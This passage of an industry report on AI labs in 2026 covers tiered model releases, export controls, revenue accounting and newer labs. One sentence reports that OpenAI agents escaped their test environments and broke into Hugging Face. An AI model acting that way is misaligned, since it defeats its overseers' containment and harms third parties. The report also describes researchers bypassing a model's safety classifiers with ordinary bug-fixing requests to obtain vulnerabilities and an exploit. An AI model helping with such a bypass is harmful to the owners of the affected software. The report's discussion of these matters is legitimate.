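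OpenAI became slightly more open. After DeepSeek's success, Sam Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history on open models. In August 2025 it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2, both much smaller than its flagship. The open models from leading American labs are now mostly small or old, which limits what the labs lose to rivals.

### Mythos and Fable

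Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 as its most advanced model, and had no plans to offer it to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to approved organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they would use it to find and repair their own weaknesses.

On 9 June Anthropic tried to serve both groups with one model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, have the same underlying model but different safeguards. Fable's include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. The classifiers should stop a request for a complete attack on a bank's software. They should also stop a request to search a program for security holes, since attackers and defenders both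 need that. Anthropic also sets them to block a safety margin of requests that are probably innocent, so that a trick that gets past them (a "jailbreak") is more likely to unlock something in the margin than something harmful. Many users complained that the margin was too wide.

Three days after the release, at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and cited an American official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it.

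The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read code and fix its bugs. When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

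Nearly all of this detail comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales. But the results are specific enough for others to check, and Anthropic says the government's testing centre found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. Amazon sells competing models, but it also owns a large part of Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a shutdown.

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). In that time Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

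Anthropic then proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four points: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last, because the request was so ordinary. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would have to follow the standard, are helping to draft it.

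The two-level arrangement continued on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and the shorter wait

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in stages, starting on 28 October with a small group of cybersecurity experts. It planned to add others from its Fairwind programme, which has 650 partners. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon scored 54.8 per cent on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, against 42.4 for GPT-6 Astra. Google ran such tests without Carbon's usual safeguards, according to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*, so the scores show what the model could do for an attacker who had bypassed those safeguards.

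Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses and subscribers paying $100 a month on 10 November, 13 days after the first release. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that the early users had quickly found "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Thirteen days is often too short to fix such flaws and get every customer to install the fix.

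OpenAI also held back a model that summer, slowing work on Astra after its agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) lists less flattering explanations for the labs' sudden caution: they might want to shut out competitors, cut their spending before going public, or save scarce computing power. He also thinks they may simply have been alarmed by what they saw. OpenAI released Astra in September, which fits a short safety delay better than a plan to slow the whole industry.

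### Government vetting before release

American officials were already testing models by agreement with developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An early draft of a presidential order would have made review before release compulsory, but the version Trump signed on 2 June made it voluntary. The order asks developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who fears officials could use the process against companies in dispute with the administration. Anthropic was in such a dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

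The White House finished the detailed rules in August and decided not to publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people at the briefings, that the rules cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without defining either term clearly. Companies must keep a model in a high-security environment during review and log everyone who uses it. Open models are exempt, although no government can recall them. In theory an American lab could avoid review by publishing its best model's weights, but the lost sales would far outweigh the time saved.

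The rules also depend on a small office, the government's testing centre. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing research and now reported informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about as much as Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX costs every six hours.

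On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a second voluntary agreement, an accord on audits and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, as of 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord deals mainly with how companies supervise their models, and it does not give the government a veto over releases.

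Calling the reviews voluntary is somewhat misleading, because the government can still use export controls, as it did against Fable ten days after Trump signed the June order. A developer that refuses a review risks a compulsory order later. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear and public procedures. The order against Fable took effect immediately, gave no detailed reasons, and did not follow clear or public procedures.

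### Cutting off a competitor

A developer can also refuse access for commercial reasons. Anthropic did so in June 2025, when it cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf at the time, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service.

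OpenAI used the same power against SpaceX after SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool that offers models from several developers. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, the latest date its contract allowed, and would not provide new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) justified this by noting that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. OpenAI's concern about distillation was reasonable, since a coding tool owned by a rival lab could collect many of OpenAI's answers.

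OpenAI's threat to pull its models from Cursor was weaker than it looked. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) cites Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI served only 5 per cent of the tool's customers. Truell had a reason to play down the loss, but Anthropic promised to keep supplying Claude, and developers could still use OpenAI's models by paying for their own API access. Anthropic was also renting extra computing power from SpaceX, so it would have taken a risk by starting a similar boycott.

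OpenAI let the November deadline pass and signed a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family and that the deal strengthens the limits on using OpenAI's outputs. Neither company has published those limits. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its share sale and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power.

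### How far the public is behind the labs

The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) counted 44 major models released by four firms in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Twelve came out in the last six weeks of that period, or one every three and a half days, compared with one every nine days earlier in the year. The count includes cheap models as well as flagships, and six of Google's eleven belong to its light Flash family. Even so, Google first released Carbon only two weeks after it made Argon widely available, so a full 30-day review of Carbon would have had to start before most customers could use Argon.

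Nobody outside the labs has measured the gap between the models they use internally and those they sell, but some dates give a rough idea. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that strong for many months. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the public got a model of that class on 9 June, at least ten weeks later.

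If the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, as Anthropic reports, and internal models follow the same trend, a head start of ten weeks is worth

2^(2.3 / 4) = 1.5

so staff could hand over tasks about 50 per cent longer than customers could. By the older trend of doubling every seven months, OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 was worth a factor of two, although the model in its hands in August 2022 had not yet had its later training. The labs also decide which internal models to announce, so the real gap may be wider. The government's reviewers may not see it either, because officials asked companies in August to submit models as close as possible to public release, and a lab can use a model for its own research long before that.

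## Finding customers

OpenAI lets most people use ChatGPT for free and earns money from subscribers, businesses and, since 2026, advertisers. Anthropic mainly charges businesses for each token they use. Large technology companies can add a model to products people already use and earn money through those products.

| Firm | Where people use the model | Who pays | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, API | Subscribers, businesses, advertisers | Over 900 million weekly users, February 2026 |
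| Anthropic | API, Claude Code, Claude apps | Mostly businesses, by use | $33.2 billion of revenue, first nine months of 2026 |
| Google | Search, Chrome, Workspace, Gemini app | Advertisers, businesses, subscribers | Over 950 million monthly users of the app, August 2026 |
| Microsoft | Office software, GitHub | Mostly employers, per person | 15 million paid Copilot seats in Office, January 2026 |
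| Meta | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook | Advertisers | 1 billion monthly users of Meta AI, May 2025 |
| SpaceX | X, Grok Build (formerly Cursor) | Subscribers, programmers | Cursor's run rate about $2 billion, February 2026 |

### Subscriptions, adverts and metered use

About 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had a consumer subscription in February 2026. Most of the others have little reason to pay. In 2025 economists from OpenAI and Harvard used software to classify a large sample of ChatGPT messages and found that 73 per cent of those sent that June were unrelated to work. Only about 4 per cent concerned programming.

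Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, but on 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing labelled adverts below ChatGPT's answers to Americans on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations. By late November the adverts were bringing in $3 billion a year, about 6 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Anthropic mocked the idea in Super Bowl commercials. Its prospectus contains no plan to sell adverts, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, but Anthropic has far fewer free users to pay for.

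Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Financial Express reports that the company expects metered use to remain the "substantial majority" of revenue. Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic puts its net revenue retention at about 900 per cent. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, explains that this means customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after counting those who left. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same year. If Anthropic measured both figures over the same periods, existing customers supplied roughly 70 per cent (9/13) of the latest year's revenue.

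Google makes money from Gemini in several ways. In January 2025 it stopped selling Gemini as a $20 add-on to Workspace, its office software, and included it in business plans, raising their standard price by about $2 a month. In Search and Chrome, Gemini both protects and threatens Google's advertising business. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. Google's search revenue has nevertheless kept growing.

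Microsoft charges employers extra for Copilot in its office software, at a list price of $30 per person a month. By January 2026, more than two years after the launch, it had sold 15 million seats, equal to about 3 per cent of its over 450 million business users. Microsoft can reach these users through software they already work in, but their employers have not bought Copilot for most of them. Meta makes little attempt to charge the public. It offers Meta AI free in its social apps, and since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with the assistant in most countries to choose which adverts and posts they see.

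### SpaceX buys Cursor

Grok reached the public mainly through X, whose users are not an obvious market for expensive business software. SpaceX gained customers for such software through the coding tool Cursor. In April 2026 it announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. It then bought Anysphere with shares.

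That price was about 30 times Cursor's reported run rate in February, while Anthropic's May valuation was about 20 times its own run rate. SpaceX also gained records of how programmers accept, correct or reject a model's suggestions, which are useful for training Grok. But many customers came to Cursor for its choice of models, and SpaceX's rivals made the best ones. OpenAI threatened that August to withdraw its models, which showed how vulnerable the business was. Anthropic supplies models to Cursor and also competes with it through Claude Code.

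### How the firms count revenue

Recognised revenue, the figure in audited accounts, counts only what a firm has delivered in a period, so it is far below the run rate when sales are growing fast. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September 2026 was $71 billion, twice its revenue for the previous twelve months.

Sales through other companies also make the developers' revenues hard to compare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that if a customer pays $100 through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the fee as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both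 methods comply with American accounting rules, which base the choice on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service.

Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and the lab spends $50 on running the model. The lab makes $30 whichever way it counts revenue. The gross method gives a margin of 30 per cent on revenue of $100, so it makes the firm look larger and less profitable than the net method, which gives a margin of 37.5 per cent on revenue of $80.

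### Reconciling $50 billion and $70 billion

In late September 2026 several news organisations put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that documents shared with investors showed nearly $50 billion. Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026) traces how the larger number arose. Investors had adjusted OpenAI's August figure upwards, to $40 billion, to match Anthropic's method. OpenAI then told them that revenue had grown by more than 70 per cent, and

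40 × 1.7 = 68

which is the figure CNBC published and others rounded up. No revenue disappeared between the two reports.

| Run rate, billions of dollars | Anthropic (gross) | OpenAI (its own method) | OpenAI (adjusted to match Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July 2026 | Over 65 | Not reported | Not reported |
| August | Not reported | Not reported | 40 |
| End of September | 71 | Nearly 50 | About 70 |
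| End of October | 81 | Not reported | Not reported |
| End of November | Not reported | About 50 | Not reported |

Anthropic and OpenAI had about the same run rate in September if both are counted gross. Many accounts instead compared Anthropic's gross figure of $71 billion with OpenAI's net figure of $50 billion, which gives Anthropic a lead of about 40 per cent. Counting both net is harder, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, to at least 17 per cent of revenue. Taking 17 per cent off Anthropic's September run rate leaves about $59 billion, 18 per cent more than OpenAI's.

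The gross comparison may overstate OpenAI's revenue relative to Anthropic's. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, a source told CNBC that the adjusted number included gross revenue from partnerships with companies like Nvidia. That is a wider category than cloud sales. Anthropic was therefore somewhere between level with OpenAI and a fifth ahead in September, and it pulled away in October. In December 2025, Dario Amodei had told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic would probably pass OpenAI's revenue within a year.

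### Whether OpenAI's growth has stalled

OpenAI's revenue run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20 per cent below its internal target, according to anonymous sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the sources blamed customers' poor reception of the new model. OpenAI replied that advertising was growing rapidly and that its business run rate had doubled in the third quarter, though growth could still have stalled after that.

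Two flat months are too few to establish a ceiling. Anthropic's run rate rose by less than 10 per cent in August and September together, then by 14 per cent in October. thezvi attributed Anthropic's weak quarter partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The companies' positions now seem to be reversed, but OpenAI has less time to recover. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on the Journal's report, says that OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, up from roughly $35 billion this year. That would require its run rate to average more than twice November's level next year.

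Operating results have diverged more than sales. In 2025 OpenAI's operating loss was $1.60 per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic's was $1.76. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's was 3 cents per dollar, on revenue of $16.96 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI reportedly lost $13.5 billion in its latest quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). A $50 billion run rate implies at most about $12.5 billion of revenue in a quarter, so OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue.

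### What outsiders can measure

Ramp, which issues payment cards to companies, tracks what share of its tens of thousands of American business customers pay each lab. In April 2026 Anthropic led for the first time, with 34.4 per cent of customers paying it and 32.3 per cent paying OpenAI. Payment records are better evidence than managers' recollections in a survey, but Ramp's customers include an unusual number of young technology firms. The records also exclude free use and anything a company buys through its cloud account, so they probably undercount Anthropic. Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's main investors, has also invested in Ramp.

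Two venture capital firms surveyed large companies, and each published a ranking led by a lab it had invested in. Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, questioned 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent of business spending on model APIs, against 27 for OpenAI and 21 for Google. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, asked 100 chief information officers early in 2026 which models their companies used regularly. OpenAI's were in use at 78 per cent of the companies and Anthropic's at 44. Both results could be right, because a company can use ChatGPT widely while spending more on Claude for its programmers.

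Spending can shift quickly between labs on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many labs' models through one account. OpenAI's share of what businesses there spent on the two labs rose from about 20 per cent in January 2026 to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker's report on the Journal's chart. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so their behaviour overstates how readily a bank would change supplier. Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz both back OpenRouter.

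Among the public, by contrast, ChatGPT leads. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 59 per cent used ChatGPT, 23 per cent Gemini, 20 per cent Meta AI and only 3 per cent Claude. Similarweb, which estimates website visits, gave ChatGPT 64.5 per cent of visits to AI chatbots in January 2026, down from about 87 per cent a year before, while Gemini rose from about 6 per cent to 21.5 per cent. These figures understate Google's reach because they leave out phone apps and Gemini's appearances inside Search.

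### What one user is worth

Suppose all 50 million of ChatGPT's consumer subscribers paid $20 a month. They would bring in

50 million × $20 × 12 = $12 billion a year

Adding $3 billion from adverts and dividing by 900 million users gives $16.70 per user a year, or about $1.40 a month. The figure is rough because many subscribers pay $8 and a few pay $200, and the number of users has probably grown since February. It also leaves out OpenAI's business sales.

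Companies pay Anthropic an average of just under $75 a month for each employee who uses Claude Enterprise for work other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 54 times the average per ChatGPT user, and programmers who run agents all day use much more.

ChatGPT's adverts earn about $3.50 a year for each user who does not subscribe, whereas Meta earned roughly $55 from advertising per daily user in 2025. The gap could narrow. Meta had spent nearly two decades building its advertising business, and its users scroll past many adverts in a session.

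### Where each model breaks

Every reply to a free user costs OpenAI money. Those $3.50 a year of adverts come to 29 cents a month, which would buy about 18 replies of 400 tokens at the list price of its flagship model. The true number is higher, because OpenAI's own costs are below its list prices and it serves free users cheaper models. Even so, its heaviest free users could easily cost more than they bring in. Subscribers can too. Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it more than expected.

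Metered pricing avoids that problem because heavy users pay more, but many customers can leave at any time. A developer can often replace one lab's API with another's by changing a few lines of code and running some tests. Anthropic is trying to make leaving harder by also selling its own applications to its API customers. More than half of its customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both the API platform and an application in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

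Better models can also reduce what customers pay when they are billed by usage. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches must run about 67 per cent more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. So far, usage has grown fast enough to make up for the lower cost per task.

Anthropic depends heavily on a few large customers. Five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. If one had left before the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $850 million in sales while still owing for most of its computing power, and its operating loss of $567 million could have more than doubled. The company has not named the five. In 2025, press reports identified its two biggest customers as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which now belong to SpaceX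 and Microsoft, so a large customer may also be a competitor with its own model to promote.

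## Starting late: the newer labs

No company founded after xAI has led a major ranking, and the leaders' spending makes it hard to see how one could. OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Three American newcomers, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, have together raised about $14 billion since 2024, not counting an Nvidia investment of undisclosed size in Thinking Machines. Their founders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind with strong research records. Journalists call such firms "neolabs", start-ups that hope to succeed with ideas the big developers have missed, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

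### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with the investor Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher. They planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing until it was ready. They hoped to avoid diverting chips and engineers to customers and facing pressure to match every rival release, but the company has no revenue and outsiders have nothing to test. SSI published no research in its first two years, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026).

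Investors accepted these terms and put in about $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross left for Meta a few months later, after Sutskever had refused to sell the company to Mark Zuckerberg. Nvidia invested in July 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts Nvidia's share at about $5 billion and the total raised at $7 billion. But according to The Insider, investors had contributed more than $3 billion before Nvidia, so if the total is right, Nvidia's share was nearer $4 billion. SSI has just over 50 employees.

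SSI had been training on TPUs in Google's cloud, and Google's parent is also an investor. The Nvidia deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research. Nvidia's engineers can judge such work better than most investors, but Nvidia also expects to sell SSI the chips.

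Sutskever argues that the field has changed in a way that favours small labs. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks more data and chips will still bring progress, but not leaps like those of the past decade. In his view, the main remaining problem is that models generalise far worse than people do, and solving it will take new ideas.

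He also told Patel that SSI might release something before reaching its final goal. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company's first model was due that month. Globes relayed speculation that the model's weights would change as it read, letting it retain documents permanently, whereas ordinary models keep them only in a temporary working space. That would be a real advance, but the evidence came from investors, anonymous testers and guesswork. No release had been reported by early December.

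### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. That July it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, selling about a sixth of the company before it had released a product. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, contributed $10 million. She holds a deciding vote on the board, which protects her from investors. Three members of the founding team, Andrew Tulloch, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, had left for Meta or OpenAI by the end of January 2026.

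In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched its first product, Tinker, an API for adapting open-weight models. An insurer, for example, could use its past claims decisions as training examples. Thinking Machines would run the training on its own computers, so the insurer would get a model that handles claims the way it does and wouldn't have to manage a cluster of chips.

Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active at a time, and accepts text, images and sound. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes it as a bet that businesses care more about having a model they can adapt than about having the smartest one. The company admitted that Inkling was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Fortune, 2026).

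Independent tests supported this. Inkling scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). That was higher than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (38) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b (24), but lower than Claude Fable 5, which then scored about 60. On the test of factual questions, where wrong answers lose marks, Inkling got 40 per cent right and about 38 per cent wrong, for a score of +2.

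Thinking Machines also relied a good deal on Chinese labs' work to build Inkling. It based the model's design on DeepSeek's V3 and, in the last phase of training, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This saved time, but it may make Inkling less appealing to companies that want an American model to avoid depending on Chinese ones.

The later models improved quickly. Artificial Analysis reported in *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) that Inkling Small, released two weeks after Inkling, scored one point lower with less than a third of the parameters. Artificial Analysis then moved to much harder tests, on which Inkling scores only 12. Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, scores 31 on those tests but takes almost three times as long per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*. In November the lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which can run on a laptop.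 It passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, so it does more computation with a small set of weights.

### The American case for open models

Reflection AI argues that customers do not control a model if its developer can withdraw it. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," said its chief executive, Misha Laskin (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Customers of Claude Fable 5 had this problem in June 2026, when a government order left them without the model for 19 days.

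This argument supports open weights but not specifically American ones, since nobody can switch off a downloaded Chinese model either. One reason to want American ones is that American firms relying on Chinese models might stop getting new versions. FutureSearch notes that China has drafted export controls that would cover the weights of its top models. American officials also want the country to compete with China's cheap models. Reflection has partnerships with the Pentagon and the Energy Department and has agreed to build models for allies such as South Korea, according to Güldağ in *Nvidia, Reflection AI’ı satın almak için masaya oturdu*. Its investors include 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, so the administration's support is not purely strategic.

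Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of DeepMind, founded Reflection in 2024 to automate programming. It turned to open models in late 2025, when it raised $2 billion, and has now raised about $4.7 billion in total. Its first model, Beam, came out on 5 October 2026 with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active.

マイナビニュース's *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) gives unusually full details of the training. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks, or

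10,500 × 28 × 24 = 7.1 million chip-hours

At an assumed $4 an hour, that stage would cost about $28 million. A GB300's peak speed is about two and a half times that of an H100, so by that measure Reflection had the equivalent of some 26,000 H100s working on Beam, about 1.5 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Beam's scores were still rising as Reflection added reinforcement learning, and the company has begun training a successor.

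In Reflection's own tests, Beam matched GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Both solved about 80 per cent of one set of terminal tasks, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved about 91 per cent. Reflection also estimated that Beam needs a third to a quarter of GLM-5.2's compute on hard reasoning problems. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, about 1.7 times as many as Beam, so the estimate implies that Beam also writes roughly half as many tokens. The estimate leaves out the compute used to read long prompts, which matters for an agent that works through a large body of code. FutureSearch gives Beam a score of about 18 on the Intelligence Index and gives 46.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model.

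Reflection rents its chips from SpaceX, at the Colossus 2 data centre, and from the cloud firm Nebius. These contracts run to 2029 and total more than $7 billion, more than the company has raised. Reflection may not stay independent. In October Nvidia, which had already invested $800 million, was in early talks to invest more, to buy Reflection, or to license its technology and hire its staff, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia in talks to deepen investment in or acquire AI startup Reflection* (2026). No deal had been reported by early December.

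Nvidia also develops its own open models, called Nemotron, and gains from other developers' open models because companies and governments that run them on their own computers have to buy chips, as *NVIDIA-Aktie*, a German article for investors, points out. In March 2026 Nvidia formed a coalition with Reflection, the French lab Mistral and six other firms to build a shared open model on its cloud. In December it announced Nemotron 4 Super for 2027, claiming "frontier accuracy" on agent tasks, which nobody can check yet (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*).

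The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, is more open than any of these companies. It publishes the training data, code and logs for its Olmo models, along with copies of each model saved partway through training, so researchers can study why a model behaves as it does. The largest Olmo 3 model has only 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 is not trying to reach the frontier. Some of its compute comes from a $152 million project that Nvidia and the National Science Foundation announced in 2025.

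### How far behind they are

Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta. The company is based in Paris but competes with American developers for researchers and investors. It is building world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings will change, including in response to an action, instead of predicting the next word as language models do. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and does not expect to sell anything for about five years.

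The scores below use the index as it stood in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65.

| Lab | Founded | Money raised | Time to first model | Best score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $7 billion | None after 30 months | None | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | $2 billion, plus Nvidia's undisclosed sum | 17 months | 31 | 34 |
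| Reflection AI | 2024 | About $4.7 billion | About 2½ years | 18 | 47 |
| AMI Labs | December 2025 | $1.03 billion | None yet | None | Not comparable |

xAI released its first Grok model eight months after it was incorporated, when it had raised only about $135 million. The newer labs have had more money at the start and taken longer.

### Whether entry is closed

Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argued in November 2025 that newcomers could struggle because they need enormous computing power, access to data and investors who will tolerate years of losses, and a single large training run could soon cost $1 billion. That argument is stronger now because Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for much of their research from sales, and their staff use models that outsiders cannot get. If those models speed up research as much as the labs hope, a rival that starts later will fall further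 behind each month.

Cloud firms are also tightening credit. Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing* reported in November 2026 that they were asking some start-ups that run models for customers to pay up to half of a contract in advance. If they ask the same of new labs, a lab will need billions in cash before it trains anything. Larger firms may absorb promising start-ups, as happened to several in 2024 and 2025.

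The optimists' best evidence is that any given level of ability is getting cheaper. In August 2026 Willison drew attention to Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the time, one point below two Chinese models with roughly 750 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Those models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so Qwen saves less computation than the parameter counts suggest, but it fits on far cheaper hardware. Because Alibaba is a very large company, this result leaves open whether a start-up can reach the frontier.

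Inkling 2 Small is better evidence on that question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the world's leading model in late February 2026, scored about 30 on the harder tests that Artificial Analysis introduced in September. Thinking Machines, a lab with about 100 people, had a model roughly as good by November, around nine months later. The comparison is approximate because the tests keep changing. By then the leading score had risen to 65, so Thinking Machines was still far behind the frontier.

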